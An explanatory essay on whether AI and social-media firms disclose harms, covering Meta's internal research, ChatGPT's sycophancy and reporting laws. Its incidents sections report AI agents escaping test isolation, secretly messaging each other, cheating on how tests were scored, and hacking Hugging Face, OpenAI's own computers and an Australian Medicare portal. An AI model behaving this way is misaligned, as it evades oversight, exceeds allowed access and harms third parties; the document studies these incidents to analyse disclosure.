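In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It must have lost some of its most devoted users as a result, although by then it faced several lawsuits and close attention from regulators. On 12 October 2026 the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needs court approval.

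The bankruptcy is weak evidence that harmful engagement is unprofitable. The lawsuits probably contributed, but running a chatbot for millions of people who mostly pay nothing is expensive, and larger rivals offered similar characters. The people who had built the app and made the early decisions also escaped most of the loss, because they no longer shared the company's fate when it failed. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death and two months before his mother sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, hire its founders and buy out its early investors.

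### Meta's internal research

Social media firms faced the same conflict before AI developers did, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed far more about what they knew. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. A 2019 slide about Instagram, the company's photo app, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook had not published this research.

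The company replied that the slide referred only to girls who already had such problems. It said that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The objection is reasonable, because asking teenagers what an app does to them is a weak way to measure its effects. Outside researchers could have raised it years earlier if Facebook had let them see the surveys.

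Meta also ran a stronger study. School districts suing the company say that in 2020 it had people stop using Facebook for a week, and that the participants then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the districts, Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and one employee compared staying silent to what tobacco companies did. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and may feel better because they expect to.

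The leak may have made Meta more reluctant to research harm from its products. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since 2022. If the employees are right, Meta acted like Arlen and Kraakman's unmonitored firm by avoiding creating evidence that others could use against it.

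Scam advertisements are a simpler case, because nobody argues that they are good for users. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day. Meta generally banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspicious advertisers more, which discouraged some of them and brought in more money from the rest.

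The documents contain something close to the calculation in this section's first example. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, that revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. A firm that compares those sums has a strong financial reason to act slowly and say little.

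Meta called the documents a selective view. It said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 58% in 18 months. According to the same documents, Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from such advertisements to 7.3% by the end of 2025, so it did intend to give up some of the money. But it had not told the public how much it thought it was making from them, and people who lost their savings to an advertisement on Facebook had no way to find out.

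Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026 over harm to young users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the eight states' claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just settled. This similarity is a reason to look for the same kind of internal research at AI firms, but not evidence that it exists.

### Firms that disclosed harm or accepted less engagement

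OpenAI has published figures that no law required it to release and that a firm intent on protecting engagement might have hidden. On 27 October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

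The figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with 800 million users will have many such people among them. OpenAI could therefore publish the numbers without admitting fault. It did so five days after the Raines amended their complaint, and announced at the same time that its latest model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77%. Still, the estimates let outsiders see the size of the problem, and few other AI firms have published anything similar.

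OpenAI also displeased some users when it made its product less flattering. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it safer. Some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI let paying customers go back to GPT-4o within days, and in October it promised a friendlier ChatGPT. That month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

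The company did not give in completely. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from people attached to it. By the company's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the decision put little revenue at risk. Facebook had once accepted a larger loss. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Facebook was very profitable and had no close rival, so it could bear the loss more easily than a firm under the pressure that Turley described.

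Whether a firm profits from heavy use also depends on how it charges. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she chats for ten minutes a day or five hours, and longer conversations cost more to run. The firm therefore gains from keeping her subscribed but not from prolonging her conversations. Advertising gives it a reason to prolong them, because every extra hour is another chance to show an advertisement. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent.

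Users' trust is a limited safeguard against flattering chatbots because flattery doesn't reliably destroy it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that only about 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust, while roughly 10% were positive about the flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering chatbot more, and many described it as objective or honest. A customer who thinks the advice is honest has no reason to cancel her subscription or report an incident.

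## What AI firms have reported, and when

A company whose servers have been hacked may well notice the harm and say so, unlike the user of a flattering chatbot. If AI developers disclose failures mainly to protect themselves, they should admit those that victims can detect sooner than those that only the developer can see. Events in 2026 allow a rough test of this. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were training or testing them, and only some of the victims noticed.

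### Five incidents compared

The table covers four incidents involving agents and an older incident in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its day counts begin at the start of each incident.

| Incident | Who was harmed | Who noticed first | When the victim learned | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Detected it itself; learned of OpenAI's role after 9 days | After 5 days; OpenAI's role after 10 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
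| OpenAI's agents take over its research computers, 19 July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Same day | After 17 days | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | Services Australia | OpenAI, by 12 August | After 83 days | After about 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's agents hack three companies, found in 2026 | The three companies | Anthropic, reviewing its records | Not before the review | Not before the review | Anthropic |
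| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | The pedestrian | The pedestrian; Cruise within hours | At once | After 22 days | California's motor vehicle regulator |

A firm can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the delay between noticing and reporting is more revealing. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day it linked the attack to its own agents, and told the public a day later. It knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency concerned.

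### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some of their safeguards switched off, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, an alert about the company's own systems led staff to investigate on 19 July. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two. The two companies compared findings and realised that they had probably been investigating the same attack.

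By the time of its announcement, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. According to Reuters reporting summarised in Security Affairs (Paganini, 2026, *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*), the FBI had also heard about the attack before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI's prompt announcement is therefore weak evidence that it would report a failure nobody else could trace to it.

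The announcement also made OpenAI look slightly better than it should have. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had discovered by itself that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, when it needed Hugging Face's help to connect the activity to the attack. The technical report is much clearer on this point.

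Outsiders pressed OpenAI for that report. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, and executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised the next day to publish its findings but gave no date. The report took about a month, which is quick for an investigation of this size; the NTSB often takes a year or more to investigate an air crash.

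OpenAI had also had several warnings before the attack:

- In May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Staff found the next day that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

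OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet by another route.

As far as OpenAI knew, these were near misses, and it handled them mostly with private fixes, as United did in 1974. Nothing suggests that anyone tried to hide them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

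OpenAI did promptly report one flaw, which the agents had exploited, to JFrog, the maker of the software behind the shared service, on 6 July. OpenAI could block the flaw on its own computers but could not fix JFrog's product. This fits the earlier argument that people report faults when they depend on someone else to fix them. However, security engineers routinely tell software makers about flaws, so professional habit may explain the report just as well.

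### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

The alert on 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI itself. Agents in further tests had gained extensive control of its research computers. Within hours staff were deleting accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work on the experimental model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI first described the earlier months of misbehaviour, along with this intrusion, at a security conference on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) covers the talk. Nobody outside the company was likely to discover the intrusion, so OpenAI might have kept it quiet. But leaving it out would have been awkward, because the alert had led OpenAI to investigate its agents. OpenAI gives that as one of its reasons for including it.

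Being the victim seems to have made OpenAI act faster, but it is less clear that it made the company more open. The test continued after the alert of 27 June, which concerned agents that had not yet disrupted anyone's work. When the agents knocked out a service that OpenAI's own researchers used, staff shut the test down within a day. They also had much stronger evidence by then, so self-interest may not fully explain the faster response. But the public waited 17 days to hear about the attack on OpenAI's computers, a week longer than it waited to hear about OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face.

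### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health system, and retrieved files, including some that were not public. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the break-in.

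OpenAI also did not notice the breach until it reviewed its records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it sent an email about it to Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it at the United Nations on 23 September.

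Fear of being caught does not easily explain that email. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might not have come to light without the email. If OpenAI had been thinking only about this breach, it could probably have said nothing without being caught.

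The four-week delay is harder to defend. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to tell victims even when it has only partial information. He also accepted that the company should use better channels. A public tip-off inbox suits a stranger reporting a flaw in a government website, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited such a flaw.

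OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had noticed its breach, on the same day, but told the victim of the Medicare breach, which had not noticed, only after a month. This fits the prediction, but the two breaches also differed in seriousness. The attack on Hugging Face was a large, coordinated break-in, while the Medicare breach was one of many smaller incidents that OpenAI was sorting through at the time. A company might reasonably deal with the worst case first.

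OpenAI was also only partly to blame for the public's wait. The documents show government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before ministers were ready, and two weeks passed between the email and Albanese's speech. The victim of an embarrassing failure may also want to keep it quiet, at least for a while. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese later called OpenAI constructive and open in its dealings with the government.

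### Anthropic's review of its records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and announced that its agents had hacked three outside companies. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said at the October hearing that the company had also looked for break-ins at Australian government systems and found none.

A report can help people who had no part in the original failure. Anthropic, for example, looked for a type of misbehaviour because a competitor had described it, much as a crew might check a chart after reading another crew's warning.

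OpenAI's disclosure probably also made it easier for Anthropic to disclose. Admitting that its agents have hacked a third party damages a firm's reputation less when a rival has just admitted something worse, so g, the profit lost through disclosure, is smaller. Silence also becomes riskier because journalists and officials start asking every laboratory the same question, which raises a, the expected penalty for concealment. The first firm to report is therefore likely to lose more than the second. Anthropic still had to choose to search, which a firm trying to avoid creating evidence against itself would not have done.

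### Cruise's account of the dragging

Cruise did the opposite. Its staff had watched the full video of the dragging by early morning on 3 October 2023, the day after the accident. A law firm Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

In those meetings Cruise's staff tried to show the video but did not mention the dragging aloud. According to the law firm, a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also gave journalists a version of the video that ended before the car started moving again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and most of the public learned about the dragging from that decision.

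The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, which a human driver had caused. They may have felt they were defending the company against an unfair accusation, which would make it easier to leave out the part that was the car's fault.

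The pedestrian knew what had happened to her, but she was too badly hurt to explain it to the press, and Cruise held the best evidence. Victims who detect a failure can't make a firm disclose it unless they can also make themselves heard.

Cruise's financial penalties for misreporting were small, totaling about $2.1 million, well below the pedestrian's reported settlement. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report, and $112,500 to a Californian regulator. Losing its permits hurt the company much more, so a manager who considered only the fines could have wrongly concluded that concealment was worth the risk.

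### Evidence that OpenAI was candid

OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after its report on Hugging Face. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It had also told more than 100 organisations that its agents had been involved in security incidents affecting them. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more cases.

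According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI told state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all 19 published cases are among those incidents, OpenAI had publicly described at most 24% of them by mid-October. This estimate is rough, and the real share could be higher, because the two figures come from dates a month apart and one published case might cover several losses of control. OpenAI may also have had good reason to let some victims decide whether to go public.

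Telling a victim is also a form of reporting, and OpenAI has sent more than 100 such notifications. That is a large number for a firm said to have no motive to report, and it makes OpenAI look far more forthcoming than its published cases do.

OpenAI had several possible motives for its disclosure. The most likely is that it expected to be found out. Many of its employees knew about the search, and any of them could have talked. The victims could also have discovered the break-ins themselves. If each of 100 victims had an independent 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 95%, and that discovery would have prompted questions about the rest. With three victims, as in Anthropic's case, the chance is only about 9%. Anthropic's disclosure may therefore be better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, although Anthropic would also have had to worry about its own staff and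 about investigators.

Concern for its reputation could lead a firm either to report a failure or to hide it. OpenAI had promised openness, so it would have looked much worse if someone else had exposed the attack later. It also had something to boast about. Its first statement said the attack involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. An aircraft maker cannot use a crash to advertise its aircraft, but a model that breaks into a well-defended company is plainly powerful, and some customers will want to buy it. For a failure like that, part of g may be negative.

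Legal requirements explain only some of the disclosures. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but California did not require a report, and the law did not require OpenAI to publish a detailed account or invite outside investigators. At the Australian hearing, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, as one would expect if each would rather report under a rule that also binds its rivals than report alone.

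The remaining possible motive is conscience, which nobody can observe directly. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) contains an apology, and Kwon flew from the United States to repeat it in person, but a firm that was merely worried would do the same. The search is somewhat better evidence of conscience. It found failures that nobody had accused OpenAI of, and a firm that cared only about liability might have searched less thoroughly. But after the Hugging Face incident, it would have been reckless not to find out what else the agents had done.

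### METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. The findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

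About 1,200 agents communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some of their reasoning showed them joining in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The firm let outsiders see this reasoning, which it would not have done if it had hoped to minimise the incident.

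OpenAI set most of the investigation's limits. The investigators did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own computers or how OpenAI had responded, so they could not judge whether OpenAI had missed warnings or told the victims too late, the questions that matter most here. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

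METR was also unusually frank about its own incentives. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. In a footnote, METR says it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. The ATSAP committees faced a similar problem when they avoided asking questions at a controller's workplace, because people who rely on voluntary disclosure have a reason to go easy on whoever provides it.

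A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted AI firms to give a neutral body the kind of access that the NTSB has. METR has since asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would need complete records, staff interviews, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search their training data for similar behaviour.

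### The cost of candour

OpenAI's email to Services Australia led to a parliamentary hearing, a government review and calls for criminal charges. OpenAI promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A manager at another firm might reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

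However, a good deal of the anger was about the delay, so the backlash was partly a response to late disclosure rather than to disclosure itself. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese announced the breach and also criticised how OpenAI had responded. If OpenAI had telephoned the agency on 12 August, it would still have faced questions about the agent, but not about why it had waited a month.

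California's lawsuit mixes the two in the same way. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, sets out the main claims:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and so broke state law on unfair business practices and created a public nuisance.
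- It misled the public about its safeguards and about the attack.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It said the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

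That complaint has some truth to it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own report describes several such signs, with dates, so publishing it helped the state make that case. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. The FAA would not use a pilot's report to NASA against her. Lawyers at other laboratories will have noticed that an AI firm has no such protection.

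But the lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI allegedly refused to disclose. If the state is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI was much less open about the rest than about the incidents it chose to describe. No court has yet tested either side's account. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, notes that Bonta began investigating after the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public. OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation even if it had published nothing further.

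The fines could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, less than it was spending each day on searching its records. California courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total much higher. The state also wants a court order restricting OpenAI's practices and compensation for anyone who lost money.

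In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic face similar treatment, even though Anthropic's disclosed incidents have attracted far less attention. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both firms how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. If the Act does apply, the Commission can fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

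Both firms had disclosed their agents' break-ins before the Commission acted. The inquiries may be entirely justified, since a regulator should not ignore admitted hacking. But they also mean that a laboratory that searches its records and publishes what it finds may be more likely to face an investigation than one that does not search.

### How developers respond when others report the harm

Most of the evidence so far concerns failures that the developer disclosed itself. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines what happens after somebody else reports the harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database's founders modeled it on aviation's incident databases, but it has no investigators and depends on what journalists have already published.

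In March 2025 the AI incident database held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents. Since 2023 its editors have tried to mark any official response from a system's developer or the organisation using it, and by then they had marked 163 reports, concerning 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read these and found that 97% did not fit the database's definition, which requires the firm to acknowledge the incident directly and on its own initiative. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians. Others were comments that companies made only because a journalist or regulator asked, and these often blamed the user or another firm.

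That left five official responses. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another came from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. A third came from Google after its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis. In each case the firm could hardly have denied what happened. The firms said they would learn from the incidents, but gave outsiders almost no useful information about them. OpenAI's accounts of Hugging Face and of the flattering GPT-4o update were far more useful.

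The rate of five responses to 962 incidents is misleadingly low. The editors began marking responses only in 2023 and will have missed some, and many incidents involve anonymous fraudsters, who do not issue statements. Comparing types of incident is fairer. Responses were no more likely when the same organisation had built the system and was using it, even though this made it obvious who was responsible. Those cases made up almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with any marked response.

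Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get better answers than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted members of the public, but opened a formal investigation within a month when its technology harmed another organisation. The cases in the table are consistent with this. The pedestrian in San Francisco had no security team or audience, whereas Hugging Face had both, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* shows that the company's chief executive used them.

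The sample is very small, and the cases differ in other ways. Chatbot insults are easier to explain in a blog post than damage to a company. But the pattern is discouraging for ordinary users, who were among those harmed in 35% of the database's incidents. If a firm responds mainly to victims who can embarrass it, someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home will probably hear nothing from it.

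### Failures that remain secret

These cases make firms look more candid than they are, because somebody eventually told the public about all of them, and no table can include the failures that firms successfully hid.

Suppose a firm has 100 incidents and victims detect 20 of them. The firm admits those 20 and volunteers another 10. Outsiders would know of 30 incidents, and the firm would have acknowledged every one, so it would seem perfectly honest even though it had disclosed only 30% of its failures. If a second firm also had 100 incidents and victims detected 20, but it volunteered no others, outsiders would know of only 20. The more secretive firm would then appear to have the safer product.

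For the same reason, OpenAI's long list of incidents does not show that its agents behave worse than other companies' agents. OpenAI may have tested more agents with fewer safeguards, or looked harder for incidents. If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has found the same problem, some of the others have published much less about it.

Some failures go unreported because the firm has not noticed them. OpenAI did not record the Medicare breach for about two months, and found it only by searching billions of test and training runs. A firm that keeps poorer records, or deletes them sooner, could honestly say that it knows of no such incident.

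Researchers could partly check how much AI developers disclose by adapting Hassel's method of comparing two lists of shipping accidents. They would collect incidents that victims or investigators discovered independently, and count how many the developer had already disclosed. The attack on Hugging Face would count as one OpenAI had not already disclosed, because Hugging Face announced it first. A reliable estimate would need dozens of cases, and would probably still overstate the share of incidents that firms disclose, because a firm has more reason to disclose a failure it expects someone else to discover.

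## Ways to give AI firms a reason to report

AI developers seldom face the same danger as their users, so lawmakers, insurers and technology companies have proposed other ways to motivate reporting. In the earlier inequality, a firm reports when s·Δp·H + a + m exceeds c + g. Liability raises s, the exposure share. A legal duty to report raises a, the penalty for silence, and legal protection lowers c, the cost of disclosure. The profit a firm loses when a fault becomes known, g, is harder to change except by keeping reports confidential.

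### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts make AI developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Ordinary compensation leaves out the worst risks, because a firm that killed a million people could not pay compensation for them all, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

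In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a developer that runs a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, the expected harms are $1 billion and $80 billion. The court would spread the total over the harms the firm can pay for. If the firm could expect ten such harms, each would carry about $8.1 billion in punitive damages.

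Weil puts the limit of current insurance at about $10 billion, enough to compensate for roughly 1,000 deaths. The risk of greater harm would count towards the punitive damages, unless the firm proved it could buy more cover. This would largely solve the problem of firms that can't afford to pay for a catastrophe, because they would pay for it in instalments before it happened.

Liability would also work when regulators don't know how to make AI safe, since the firm would have to find out for itself. Three other writers had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability directly addresses the danger developers impose on everyone else.

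The proposal would probably make firms more careful but could also make them more secretive. Suppose a firm discovers that its agent injured someone who doesn't know AI was involved. If the firm tells her, she can sue for her own loss plus $8.1 billion, which would outweigh any realistic fine for staying silent.

Weil accepts a related objection in the comments on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Firms might work hard to eliminate the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore award the largest punitive damages where preventing the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. That improves a firm's choice of precautions, but the firm still gains by hiding any incident it fails to prevent.

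Courts are unlikely to adopt the proposal soon, as Weil himself says. They currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court limits the amount. Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should depend on how often wrongdoers escape paying, and courts did not adopt that idea either. Weil thinks a state legislature is more likely to act, although some of the legislators he has talked to are afraid of upsetting technology companies.

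As a smaller change, courts could treat the training of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims would then no longer have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Discounts for firms that disclose

A law can reduce the conflict between liability and reporting by lowering penalties for firms that report their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that would give firms a reduced penalty or immunity if they find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded. Arlen and Kraakman recommended much the same approach for corporate crime.

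The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a policy like this since 1995. A company that finds a breach through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60 can escape the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. That condition is sensible, but a discount would therefore do little to encourage AI firms to report a profitable fault such as sycophancy, because a firm that reported it would avoid a fine but have to give up the revenue from it.

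A discount on government fines also does not protect firms from private lawsuits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Survey respondents often overstate what they would do, but fear of lawsuits appears throughout the research on hospitals.

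Aviation has a partial solution. Federal law stops anyone from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collected. Congress could protect AI incident reports in the same way and leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence. People harmed by a chatbot might then struggle to do so, because the firm usually holds most of that evidence.

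### Insurance

Most insurers that cover harm from AI agents never decided to do so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says most of this risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning cyber and liability policies that may have to pay for such harm because they do not mention AI. Insurers are now writing exclusions for AI, and since January 2026 standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk have let American insurers leave generative AI out of general liability policies.

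A few insurers have started to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, on terms that vary considerably. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policy.

An exclusion raises s by leaving the firm with its own losses, whereas a policy lowers s by passing them to the insurer. But an insurer with many customers has a better reason to circulate warnings than any of them does. In the earlier example of ten AI firms, a report costs its author $2 million and saves each firm $500,000. A firm that has already fixed the fault without telling the others gains nothing more by reporting it. An insurer that covers the other nine would save up to $4.5 million, so it could refund the reporting firm's $2 million through lower premiums and still save up to $2.5 million.

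Insurers can also require reports. A customer that wants its claim paid has to tell the insurer what happened, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers demand a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Its best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers pooled records of malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. The lessons helped sharply reduce anaesthesia deaths. But nobody files a claim for a near miss, so a database of claims would lack most of what the ASRS collects.

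AI insurance also has a problem of scale. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. For the time being, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at one of those suppliers. That is prudent, but it removes the insurers' stake in the faults that most need reporting. (The lead author works for an AI insurance company, so the general enthusiasm for insurance is not surprising.)

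For the largest disasters, the same work suggests a mutual insurer jointly owned by the leading developers. Each would help pay for the others' failures, as American nuclear operators already do. With ten equal members, the firm in the example would recover a tenth of the $4.5 million its report saved the others, or $450,000. That is less than the $2 million the report cost, so the insurer would probably have to make reporting a condition of membership.

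### Laws that require reporting

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. The table compares the three laws that matter most to the leading American firms.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
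| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fines apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, adds firmer reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for a serious injury.

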